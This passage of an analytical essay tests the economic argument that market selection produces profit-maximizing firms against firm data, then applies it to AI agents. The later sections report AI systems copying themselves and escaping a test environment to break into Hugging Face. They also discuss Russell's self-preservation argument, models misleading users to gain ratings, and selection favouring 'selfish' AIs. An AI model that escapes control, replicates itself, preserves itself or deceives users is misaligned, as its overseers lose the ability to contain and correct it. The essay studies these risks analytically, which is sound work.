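Suppose Greta joins the ticket market. She puts 62 per cent of her money on wet when the order form lists "wet" first and 58 per cent when it lists "dry" first, although she would agree that the order has no bearing on the weather. Her choices are incoherent, while Emil's always fit his belief that the chance of wet is 50 per cent. Yet her wealth grows by about 1.9 per cent a year relative to his, and she will drive him out of the market.

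Dora would drive out Greta in turn, but if they started with equal wealth, she would need about 2,600 years to hold 90% of the total. Selection against Greta's incoherence is only as strong as the losses it causes, and hers are tiny. They could be much larger if somebody exploited the inconsistency directly, for example with a money pump, which charges a person a little each time she makes a series of trades that follow her preferences and lead back to where she started.

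Greta's incoherence is also hard to prove. Blume and Easley show that any rule for turning past events into forecasts matches some set of beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. Someone who saw only her bets could suppose she thinks the order of the form predicts the weather. An observer has to know something about her actual beliefs to call her incoherent. We may therefore learn little about survivors from their apparent coherence, because almost any pattern of forecasts can look coherent.

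Some people depart from expected utility more clearly. Many prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on, and no single probability for the second urn fits both choices. Condie studied traders like these, who consider a range of probabilities and judge each investment by the one that makes it look worst. According to Blume and Easley, he found that they can survive alongside expected utility maximizers with correct beliefs if total income is the same every year. In the simplest case, such a trader has a safe income and doesn't trade. If total income varies, somebody has to bear the risk. Either the others are paid for bearing it and outgrow her, or she bears some of it herself and acts like an expected utility maximizer with mistaken beliefs. In both cases she vanishes if the true probability lies well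 inside her range.

Coherence affects a trader's survival in these models only through how much she saves and how she divides her money. She can get both right without having any preferences about risk. Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues modelled markets in which all traders invest the same share of their winnings, each by a fixed rule that ignores current prices. A trader who divides her money among the assets in proportion to their expected relative payoffs drives out the others, provided none of them would come to hold the same portfolio as the market. Her choices can match those of a trader who maximizes logarithmic utility.

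## What data on real firms show

Economists can check two parts of the selection argument against factory records, surveys of managers and supermarket price data. Alchian, Enke and Friedman all expected competition to hurt inefficient firms more than efficient ones. Enke and Friedman also expected few of the surviving firms to be far from maximum profit, which Alchian doubted. The data support the first expectation much better than the second.

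### How far apart plants in one industry are

Economists usually measure a plant's efficiency by its total factor productivity (TFP), which compares its output with all its inputs together. If Y is output and K, L and M are capital, labour and materials,

TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

where a, b and c reflect how strongly output responds to each input. Two workshops with the same tools, workers and wood have the same denominator. If one makes 192 chairs a month and the other makes 100, the first has 1.92 times the TFP of the second.

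*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) compares plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. The ratio between them averaged 1.92, and it was about 2.3 in an industry one standard deviation above the average. *Why do management practices differ across firms and countries?* (Bloom and Van Reenen) puts the gap in output per employee at about four to one, and attributes half of it to differences in inputs, such as more machinery per worker.

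If two plants in an industry pay the same for their inputs, the one at the 10th percentile of productivity spends nearly twice as much on each unit as the one at the 90th. Plants at the 10th percentile and below are still in business, whereas in Enke's argument the price of wheat falls until only farms with the best method can cover their costs.

Some of these plants are just having a bad year, but Syverson reports that 60 to 80 per cent of a plant's lead or lag, measured in logarithms, carries over to the next year. At 70 per cent a year, about a sixth would remain after five years. Errors in a single year's figures make productivity look less stable than it is, so the real differences may last longer. The estimates also depend on how researchers weight the inputs, but Foster, Grim and colleagues (2015) applied several common methods to the same American plants and found a large gap with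 each.

More productive producers are more likely to survive, a finding Syverson calls robust nearly regardless of country, period or industry. A wide productivity gap between plants can still persist, for example if a tenth of the weak plants close every year and as many weak newcomers open.

Low total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't prove that a plant's owner is failing to maximize profit. Replacing old machines may cost more than the new ones would save. The gap in TFP between plants shows only that plants with very different levels of efficiency can survive competition.

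### Whether efficient plants expand

Friedman's argument also requires better firms to grow. Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, used data on individual plants to study how well labour and capital reach the plants that could use them best. They looked at revenue productivity (revenue per unit of input) rather than physical productivity (output per unit of input).

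Under Hsieh and Klenow's assumptions, all the plants in an industry should have the same revenue productivity, however much their efficiency differs. Suppose two workshops make stools and each faces a demand elasticity of 3, so its most profitable price is 1.5 times its cost. The first spends £10 on a stool and charges £15. The second is twice as efficient, so it spends £5 and charges £7.50. Both have the same revenue productivity, because they take in £1.50 for every pound they spend. A third workshop that takes in £3 for every pound is too small, since an extra pound spent there would bring in more than a pound spent elsewhere. Something must be holding it back, such as a tax or a shortage of credit.

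Hsieh and Klenow found larger gaps of this kind in China and India than in the United States. They calculated that moving labour and capital between plants until the gaps shrank to American levels would raise manufacturing TFP by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India. In lecture slides, Klenow (2022) says this misallocation may explain about half of China's TFP gap with the United States and about a third of India's.

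Klenow also reports that revenue productivity rises strongly with physical productivity, especially in developing economies. In the model, this means the most efficient plants are the furthest below the size they should be. They earn more on each pound of inputs, as Friedman expected, but they haven't expanded enough to bring that return down to their rivals' level.

However, this method can't detect bad decisions, because the model assumes that every plant maximizes profit within whatever limits it faces. A workshop that charges too much sells few stools and earns a lot on each pound of inputs, so in the data it looks just like a well-run workshop that can't get a loan.

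In richer data on management, firm size fits the selection argument better. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that better-managed firms tend to be larger, and that this link is stronger where competition is stronger. They also found that older firms are better managed on average and vary less in management quality. Selection would produce this age pattern if badly managed firms closed young, but so would learning if firms improved with experience. We can't tell from the pattern alone how much each contributed.

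### Selection on profitability

Markets reward profitable firms, and efficiency is only one source of profit. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Most data record only revenue, which combines the two.

Suppose two workshops each spend £1,000 a week on the same inputs. One makes 100 chairs and sells them for £12 each. The other makes only 60 but sells them for £20 each because it has a good location. Both take in £1,200 and make £200 in profit, so a researcher who sees only revenue will call them equally productive. Selection on profit will favour neither, even though the first survives because it is efficient and the second because customers pay more for its location.

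Foster and colleagues found that physically productive plants tend to charge lower prices, while plants with high revenue productivity tend to charge higher ones. Earlier studies that used revenue had therefore confused the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and understated both. Syverson adds that physical productivity varies more between plants than revenue productivity does, because efficient plants' low prices reduce their revenue productivity.

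This partly supports Friedman, whose argument was about profit, because selection on profit is stronger than the revenue figures suggested. But a business may be profitable because its owner's grandfather chose a good location, and that profit then lets its pricing mistakes persist.

### Badly managed firms

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, surveyed 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and Britain about how they were run. Firms with better management practices were more productive and more profitable, had higher stock-market values relative to their assets, and were more likely to survive. But every country had a long tail of very badly managed firms.

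Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that passed control to the eldest son. Competition and family firms together accounted for about half of the tail of badly managed firms, by the paper's estimate. This supports the view that competition disciplines firms, though the other half of the tail remains unexplained. A family that inherits a firm can escape some of that discipline, because it doesn't have to satisfy outside investors and can accept lower profits as long as the firm covers its costs.

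A randomised trial can show that good management causes high profits, whereas a survey can't, because profitable firms may have more money to spend on management. PEDL (2017), a research programme on private enterprise in developing countries, describes a trial in which Bloom and several colleagues gave manufacturing firms help from management consultants. The help cost about $250,000 a firm and raised a typical firm's profit by $325,000 in the first year.

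These firms had been passing up profit, as Lester had inferred about American companies in the 1940s, and they had survived anyway. As in Alchian's race in which everybody is loafing, a badly run firm is safe if its rivals are also badly run, and possibly none of them will learn what better management would earn until one of them tries it.

According to PEDL's summary of the research, competition improves management by "thinning the ranks of badly managed firms" and by giving the survivors a reason to improve. These are Alchian's adoption and adaptation. The trial suggests that in some industries neither had improved management much.

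### One price for every store

The most direct test compares what large, established firms do with what would have been most profitable. *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) makes this comparison for American supermarkets, using weekly sales of 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores between 2006 and 2014. The stores belonged to 64 chains, and each chain had to appear in the data in at least eight of the nine years, so the sample consists of chains that survived.

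Stores in the same chain often serve customers with very different incomes. In the average chain, income per person is $23,100 at the 10th-percentile store and $41,600 at the 90th. Richer customers react less to prices, so a chain that maximized profit would charge them more. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated each store's elasticity of demand from how its sales responded to price changes. Within the typical chain, it ranged from 2.22 at the less price-sensitive stores to 2.81 at the more sensitive ones. For a product with a marginal cost of $1, the formula used earlier to find the best price for a stool gives about $1.82 at the less sensitive stores and $1.55 at the more sensitive ones, a difference of 17 per cent. The actual difference was 0.4 per cent, because most chains charged nearly the same price everywhere. They estimated that the median chain gave up $16.1 million in profit a year,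 or 1.6 per cent of its revenue.

Price differences between chains fit the theory much better than those within chains. If prices followed the formula exactly, they would rise one for one with the profit-maximizing mark-up. They rose by 0.83 for one between chains, which is statistically indistinguishable from the prediction, but by only 0.09 between stores of the same chain. An economist who knew only each chain's average prices could reasonably have concluded that supermarkets maximize profit.

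A chain's habits strongly determine its stores' prices, as mergers show. In eight mergers, 114 stores changed chains. Their customers stayed much the same, but their prices promptly moved from the old chain's level to the new chain's. In Nelson and Winter's terms, the new owner copied its pricing routine into the stores it bought, whether or not the routine suited them.

The mergers also helped answer an objection to the estimates. Shoppers may stock up during a one-week price cut, so their short-run response can exaggerate how they would react to a permanent change. Shoppers did react less to the permanent price changes that followed mergers than to weekly ones, with an average elasticity of about 1.4 compared with 2.0. But the stores with the more price-sensitive shoppers were largely the same by both measures, and the chains' prices ignored these differences. Using quarterly instead of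 weekly sales reduced the estimated loss somewhat.

### Why the chains keep doing it

After interviewing managers, consultants and analysts, DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspected that inertia was the main reason firms did not vary prices across stores. Pricing teams often had limited skills, and other departments would have borne the costs of a change without sharing the gains. A former executive told them, "It's probably true that not varying prices across stores is a missed opportunity", but added that there were many others and this might be one of the smaller ones.

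Calculation costs can explain only part of this uniform pricing. Winter's argument that good decisions cost money could explain why a chain doesn't work out thousands of separate prices. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that a chain could gain a lot by simply moving all of a store's prices up or down according to local income. Chains with more to gain did vary their prices more, which suggests that changing the system has a fixed cost that only a large enough gain justifies. For managers, though, the main deterrent may be having to argue with other departments.

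Another possibility is that uniform pricing is profitable because customers might resent different prices in different branches. The British supermarket Asda told a government inquiry that giving up its national prices would be "commercial suicide". DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt that this is the main reason, because few shoppers in Ohio know what a store in Wisconsin charges, and the same grocery chains vary the price of petrol from place to place.

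A single national price might also reduce price competition, because a chain that has to change its prices everywhere is less likely to start a price war in one town, so its rivals can keep their prices up too. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets, which found that national pricing may be more profitable, depending on the competition a retailer faces. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's calculation doesn't allow for rivals' reactions, so it could miss this benefit. But they found that supermarket chains with more competitors nearby were no more likely to price uniformly, so the evidence for groceries still favors inertia as the explanation.

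If inflexible pricing is a mistake, competition is unlikely to eliminate it soon. Suppose that chains with a tenth of the market switch to flexible prices, reinvest all of the extra 1.6 per cent of revenue, and gain two dollars of yearly sales for every dollar invested. They would grow about 3.2 percentage points faster than the others and would need about 140 years to reach nine-tenths of the market. Imitation could spread flexible pricing much faster, but only if other chains noticed the switch and could tell that it worked.

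DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that if incomes fell by $2,000 nationwide, chains with flexible pricing and chains with uniform pricing would both cut prices by about 1 per cent. If incomes fell by that much in only one county, flexible prices there would again fall by about 1 per cent, but uniform prices would fall by only 0.04 per cent on average. An economist who assumed that chains maximize profit would therefore predict the price response to a national recession fairly accurately, but would overestimate the response to a local factory closure by a factor of about 25.

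### Other explanations for the gaps

Some measured gaps between firms arise without any mistake or failure of competition. Syverson points out that plants with more skilled workers will look more efficient if the data count only workers or hours. Firms also take time to adjust. A workshop whose stools have suddenly become fashionable will earn an unusually high return until it can install another lathe, and in that year's data it will look as if something were keeping it too small. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Firm-Level Dispersion in Productivity* that a spread in revenue productivity may reflect obstacles to growth, differences in demand, differences in technical efficiency, or all of these.

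Errors in the records can have the same effect. Rotemberg and White (2017) note that Hsieh and Klenow acknowledged this problem. If a clerk adds a zero to a plant's revenue, the plant will seem to earn ten times as much from its inputs as it does, and according to the model it should get more of every input.

These doubts make it hard to say whether selection is getting stronger or weaker. The lecture slides *Misallocation or Mismeasurement* cite a finding by the economist Matthias Kehrig that the spread of revenue productivity in American manufacturing has risen in recent decades. This could mean that labour and capital now reach the best plants less readily than they used to. According to the slides, however, the data measure average returns, while the argument depends on the return to the next pound spent. A workshop that must employ a night watchman regardless of output will earn less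 per pound overall than a similar workshop without one, even if another pound spent on wood and labour would earn the same in both. The spread could also widen because a few plants adopt a new technology before the rest, even if selection is as strong as before.

These problems affect the consulting trial and the supermarket study less, because both estimate how much more the same firms could have earned. DellaVigna and Gentzkow list similar cases among car rental companies, baseball teams and oil and gas drillers. Their list shows that such mistakes can last for years in large firms with experienced managers and a lot of money at stake, but not how common the mistakes are, since economists are more likely to write about a firm that wastes money than one that doesn't.

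## The argument applied to AI agents

Friedman's argument ends with firms that behave as if they maximized profit, whatever their owners want. The argument about AI agents takes the same route and then goes one step further, to goals inside the systems that survive:

1. *Buyers pay for systems that reliably reach the outcomes they want.*
2. *An agent whose choices don't fit together wastes money, time or computing power.*
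3. *Investors, developers and customers fund, copy and imitate the systems that do well, and drop the others.*
4. *The systems that remain therefore behave coherently.*
5. *They therefore have coherent goals inside them.*

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the claim about waste. They expected capable agents to avoid choices that leave them worse off by their own standards, and so to come close to maximizing expected utility. The claim about copying comes mainly from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will shape AI systems as it shaped animals. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and two colleagues expect it to favour "selfish" AIs, meaning AIs with traits that expand AI influence at people's expense. This conclusion is about which traits spread, so it would hold even if the AIs were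 not coherent.

Defenders of the argument think that economic pressure clearly favours systems that reliably reach outcomes. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give an example of what developers want agents to do when instructed, which is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. But a buyer who wants an outcome may not mind who pursues it. If a program recommends a supplier and a manager places the order, the office gets its chairs without the program pursuing that outcome. Buyers also pay for control. Critics point out that modern cars are both far more powerful and safer than early ones. If customers want agents that stop when told to, competition will favour those too.

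### Money pumps and other waste

The agent that buys office supplies prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it has a contract with A. A broker offers to move it to C for £1, and it accepts because it prefers C. The broker then offers to move it to B for another £1, and then back to A for another £1, and it accepts both offers for the same reason. The agent has its original contract but is £3 poorer, and the broker can repeat the cycle. This is called a money pump, and it is the standard argument that circular preferences are costly.

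The money pump works only if a broker knows the agent's preferences, can supply all three contracts, and offers them in the right order. Otherwise the circular preferences cost the agent nothing. The developer could also stop the broker, without changing any of the three preferences, by adding a rule against paying to return to a contract the agent has recently given up. A dishonest broker has easier methods, such as a false invoice, which works equally well on an agent with consistent preferences. Philosophers who have examined the argument conclude that immunity to money pumps protects an agent less than it seems to, and that developers may do better to put their effort elsewhere.

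Firms can survive with circular preferences. Suppose three partners own the chair workshop and vote on which wood to use. Anna ranks oak above ash and ash above pine, Ben ranks ash above pine and pine above oak, and Carl ranks pine above oak and oak above ash. By two votes to one, they prefer oak to ash, ash to pine, and pine to oak. Many company boards decide by majority vote, so their preferences could be circular too, yet competition hasn't eliminated majority voting. Either hardly anyone exploits circular preferences, or voting has benefits that outweigh the losses from being exploited.

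Avoiding circles doesn't make an agent an expected utility maximizer. Mathematicians have proved that an agent behaves like one if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery ticket that might win A to an otherwise identical ticket that might win B.
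- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C, provided the chance of C is small enough, and will keep B if that chance is large enough.

Philosophers have devised money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not against those that violate continuity. Consider an agent that always pays a penny to remove a risk of losing a customer's files, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. It violates continuity and may be spending money badly, but it doesn't face a certain loss.

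Incoherence can also waste money when nobody exploits it, and this supports the argument better than the money pump does. Suppose the agent pays £5 to have one parcel arrive a day sooner, and the same morning refuses to pay £1 to speed up another, equally urgent parcel by a day. Reversing these choices would still speed up one parcel by a day and would save £4. But if the office spends £2,000 a week, £4 is only 0.2 per cent of that. Supermarket chains have stayed in business while losing a larger share of their revenue through uniform pricing.

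Some AI researchers look for "selection theorems", results about the kind of agent that a selection process will favour. Many of these results show only that an agent of another kind could do better with a different strategy. They do not show that selection will find that strategy, and neither did Enke's argument.

Such results also don't always point to a single goal. Suppose an agent changes supplier only if the new one is better in price or speed and no worse in the other. It behaves like a committee of two, one judging price and the other speed, in which each member has a veto. No broker can lead it through a series of changes back to a supplier it has left, because every change is an improvement. But it has no fixed rate for trading price against speed, so whether it ends up with a cheap supplier or a fast one can depend on where it started.

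An observer can describe any behaviour as expected utility maximization by choosing the utilities after seeing it. Even the agent that paid the broker £3 might count as a maximizer that enjoys changing suppliers. The claim that survivors maximize expected utility therefore predicts nothing without an assumption that limits what they value, and competition alone doesn't supply one.

### Winter's conditions for firms and for AI

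Winter showed that selection leads firms to behave as if they were maximizing profit, as Friedman argued, only under strict conditions. AI agents meet some of these conditions better than firms do and others less well.

Copying is the feature of AI agents that most clearly strengthens the selection argument. Firms can't always reproduce their own routines, but a developer can make exact copies of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses. Anyone can do the same with a prompt, the written instructions given to a model. But exact copying adds nothing new, so selection depends on new training and edited prompts for variety. Copies also keep every fault, so bad instructions can spread along with good ones. And a prompt may produce different behaviour when the developer replaces the model.

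The argument is also helped by how quickly AI agents can be replaced, since an office can change its AI purchasing agent in an afternoon. Maximizing firms that grew two percentage points a year faster than their rivals would take about 230 years to go from a tenth of an industry to nine-tenths. If the use of coherent agents grew 10 per cent a week faster than the use of others, their share would rise by the same amount in about 46 weeks.

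But somebody has to notice which agent is better. If weekly spending varies at random by about 5 per cent, an office that ran two agents side by side would need roughly 5,000 weeks of records to distinguish a 0.2 per cent difference between them from chance. A developer that pooled the records of 5,000 such offices could do it in a week. Selection among AI agents can therefore be very fast, but selecting against small inconsistencies depends on large-scale measurement.

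The argument is weaker for AI agents because only a few companies build the most capable models. With few competitors, a developer can survive because of its size and, as Schaffer showed for firms, can gain an advantage by giving up some profit to hurt a rival. Many agents also run on the same few models and may share the same inconsistencies, so competition between them has less variation to select from. There is more variety within a developer, which can train and compare many versions of a model. But the developer selects among these versions using its own tests, which may not favor the ones customers would choose.

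Outside funding further weakens the selection argument. AI developers rely heavily on investors, so they often fall under Friedman's exception for firms with outside support. An agent that loses money on every task can stay in use for years if investors believe that later versions will make money.

When tasks keep changing, the surviving agents are less likely to be optimal but more likely to be able to reason towards an outcome. If requests change faster than agents spread, selection never has time to settle, and the survivors may be far from the best possible. Change also favours agents that can work out what to do over agents that rely on fixed habits. A prompt tuned to last year's requests is such a habit, like the stool workshop's mark-up, which matched the best price only under familiar conditions.

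Making coherent choices takes computation. An agent that faces 100 yes-or-no decisions in a month has more than 10³⁰ combinations to compare if any decision can affect the others. No computer could check them all, so even a well-designed agent will take shortcuts, and some of its choices won't fit together. Calculation usually costs an AI agent much less than market research costs a chair workshop, which helps the argument. But developers could also put the effort of making an agent more coherent into teaching it more about its suppliers. Competition should still push agents towards coherence in situations they meet often and where mistakes are expensive.

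The hardest condition to judge is the unit of selection. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's objection that developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures, not whole systems that have to survive. Drexler adds that one product may use dozens of models for brief tasks, with no part that lasts. An office system might use one model to order from the cheapest supplier and another to return whatever arrives late. Each model follows a consistent policy, but if the cheapest supplier is always late, the system may order and return the same chairs every week.

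A firm has one set of accounts, so a loss in one department affects the whole firm. The parts of an AI product, however, can be selected separately. A customer may keep the whole product, the developer may keep the model and drop the prompt, and a rival may copy only the prompt. If competition acts mainly on these parts, the argument gives little reason to expect the whole product to behave coherently. The argument is stronger if someone tests the complete product and keeps the version with the lowest total cost, since such a test would soon reveal losses that one part causes elsewhere, such as returned goods.

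### Domesticated and feral AI

Hendrycks's argument led to a dispute about whether competition between AI systems resembles evolution in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the more people direct it, the less it resembles the process that gave animals their drives for self-preservation and dominance. They compare AI development to domestication. Breeders have long refused to breed from dogs that attack people, so selection has made dogs gentler towards their owners.

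An article on the website Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction. Dogs are domesticated because people decide which ones mate, while house cats mostly roam freely and are only partly domesticated. By this standard, an AI model is domesticated as long as people decide which versions to copy. Competition between developers doesn't change that, just as dogs stay domesticated when kennels compete.

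The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worried account in April 2026. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think AI agents may soon lead to systems that meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution.

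Boudry accepts their distinction, which matches his own. Developers already improve prompts and models through repeated rounds of variation and selection. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts this as domestication because people set the tests and control the copying. Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without human control could be very dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves. They disagree about how near that danger is and how reliable human control will be in the meantime.

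*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, whose commentary prompted the reply, argues that dog breeders never understood the genes they were selecting either. But a breeder who misjudged a dog might lose a few sheep, whereas Müller and colleagues have in mind failures that could threaten human society. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious threats. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore what people lose when they hold back a useful technology, and cites the resistance to nuclear power.

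Domestication also fails if the breeder can't see the trait that matters. Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines more than replace themselves. If nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly, they spread until, in every stable outcome, machines only make more machines and people consume nothing. The model assumes that machines can already reproduce, so it doesn't predict how soon this could happen. But it shows that people's preference for well-behaved machines doesn't guarantee that the market will supply them.

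Imperfect control may also create selection pressure. If attempts to stop AI systems from reproducing work on most of them, those that evade control will be left to multiply. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*.

Boudry thinks selection in the wild could produce AI with drives of its own, but only after millions of rounds. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a faster route suggested by Müller and colleagues, in which an AI system might work out what it needs to survive and then find the code for it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Alchian's firms also copied successful rules from unrelated rivals, so the comparison with markets gives some support to the idea that AI could develop such drives sooner than Boudry expects.

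Müller and colleagues argue that the threat is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. Commenters on Boudry's essay point to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents driven by OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases are reasons to be less confident that humans can control AI, but they would be evidence of selection only if escaping led to more copies of the systems that escaped.

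Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Without them, each side can classify the same incident differently.

*Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* is a 2026 paper by the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, list it among the warnings that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways. The title's claim is plausible, because a harmful trait can spread even if it doesn't benefit the system that has it at others' expense. If customers pay for quick answers and don't check them, competition may favour agents that are fast but wrong.

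### From coherent behaviour to goals

Even if competition does leave agents that behave coherently, we can't tell from selection alone what produces the behaviour. Competition keeps both an agent with a goal and an agent without one if they do equally well, just as Alchian's petrol stations served both wise and lucky travellers. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Alchian on this point because the population of agents in their simulated market adapted even though nobody had told any of them what the market rewarded.

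A better argument for expecting AI agents to have goals starts from what their work requires. A chess program can look up its moves in a table only when a few pieces are left, because a table for the whole game would be impossibly large. An agent that handles new requests every day can't rely on a table either. It may need to be goal-directed, working out which actions will lead to what the customer wants. In this argument, selection only removes the agents that fail, and we expect the survivors to have goals because agents without them would fail.

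But the argument supports only the claim that agents will be able to pursue whatever outcome somebody requests. An agent that books the cheapest flight for one customer and the fastest for another has a goal each time, but that goal needn't last beyond the booking. Boudry similarly distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include self-preservation, from the narrow, temporary targets of AI systems. A commenter on his essay replies that agents will soon pursue goals over long periods. Longer tasks would require an agent's choices to be consistent for longer, and if an agent ran a business for years, the difference between a long task and a lasting goal might matter little in practice.

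Boudry also denies that current language models deceive anyone in the full sense, because a deployed model's future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. His argument shows at most that the model lacks the kind of interest that a gene has. Having a stake in being copied is different from having a goal. A moth with deceptive markings benefits from fooling birds without representing any outcome, while a chess program can search for a winning move even if nobody will ever copy it. And AI models may in fact have a stake in being copied. If misleading users gets a model better ratings, and its developer keeps the versions with the best ratings, then misleading users helps the model spread.

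Some writers argue that AI agents would try to preserve themselves even without selection. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which implies that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation. Boudry thinks this rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. Even if Russell is right, the remark applies only to an agent that already has a goal, so it doesn't explain why an AI agent would have one.

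If competition does produce a goal, the goal may differ from what competition rewarded. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and one result is people who like sugar even when it harms them. An agent that developers kept because its customers were satisfied might be pursuing satisfied customers, high ratings or completed forms, and its behaviour wouldn't show which as long as the three occurred together. Hadfield and Koh say that AI agents are optimizers, but that we can't be sure what they are optimizing. They mention a model that researchers trained to write insecure code, which then also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

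Hendrycks's argument doesn't require AIs to have goals. In TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, he writes that selfishness requires neither malice nor sentience, and he counts an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless as selfish even if it has no intent. This is an "as if" claim, and the harm to the worker is the same whether or not the AI intends it. But an AI with its own spread as a goal would react differently to a change in what people want. An AI that spreads only because customers like its price will stop spreading when they stop buying, while one with that goal would look for another way to spread.

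## Experiments with AI agents in markets

A few researchers have simulated markets of AI agents in which they remove the agents that lose money, copy the ones that do well, and see which habits spread. Others have simulated markets in which every agent stays to the end, whatever it earns, and these experiments show that a market's performance reveals little about its traders.

### Markets without selection

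Most stock exchanges are double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both propose prices. The best bid is the highest price a buyer is currently offering, and the best ask is the lowest price a seller will take. A trade happens when somebody accepts the other side's best price.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, copied a double auction that the economist Vernon Smith had run with people and reported in 1962. Eleven buyers each have a private limit on what they will pay, from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers have minimum prices covering the same range. The buyer with the highest limit and the seller with the lowest minimum can gain $2.50 between them by trading. The next four pairs can gain $2.00, $1.50, $1.00 and $0.50, and the sixth pair, who both have a limit of $2.00, gain nothing. The traders can therefore gain at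 most $7.50 a round, which they achieve if the first five pairs all trade at the competitive price of $2.00. The market's efficiency is the share of this maximum that the traders achieve. If the first pair failed to trade and the rest did, efficiency would be 67 per cent.

Markets can be highly efficient without clever traders. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced people with programs that bid at random but could not trade at a loss. Efficiency came close to 100 per cent, which LiCalzi (2011) describes as similar to the results with human subjects.

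The rule against trading at a loss is much of the reason goods tend to go to the buyers who value them most, although nobody is trying to bring that about. Suppose a seller in Struski and colleagues' market asks $2.00. A buyer who bids at random between zero and a limit of $3.25 will meet that price 38 per cent of the time. A buyer with a limit of $2.25 will meet it 11 per cent of the time, and one with a limit of $1.75 never will.

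Gode and Sunder attributed the high efficiency of their simulated markets mostly to the structure of the auction. Critics reply that refusing to trade at a loss is rational behaviour by the traders, not a feature of the market, and that prices in the simulations don't really settle at the competitive level. Both objections weaken the claim that the market's structure alone produced the result. But an economist who saw only the efficiency figure still couldn't conclude that the traders were maximizing profit. Sunder (2022) takes a more qualified view in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, that some market outcomes hardly depend on how intelligent the traders are while others do.

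Language models do worse at this than people. Struski and colleagues told their AI traders to maximize profit, gave them the history of past offers, and ran five rounds of trading, ten times for each model. The table gives the typical percentage by which prices differed from $2.00, and the efficiency.

| Traders | Price distance, round 1 | Price distance, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 |
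|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | not reported | not reported |

By the fifth round, people were typically trading within about 7 cents of the competitive price, compared with about 23 cents in the best AI market. Prices moved fairly steadily towards $2.00 only with GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model. With the other two models, they went up and down from round to round.

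The AI traders usually beat the best offer by one cent, which put them first in line while giving up as little as possible. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap this way takes 100 offers, and each round allowed at most 300 turns. GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until the gap had almost closed before accepting an offer, and completed between two and four of the six available trades each round. Gemini traders accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, so they traded more.

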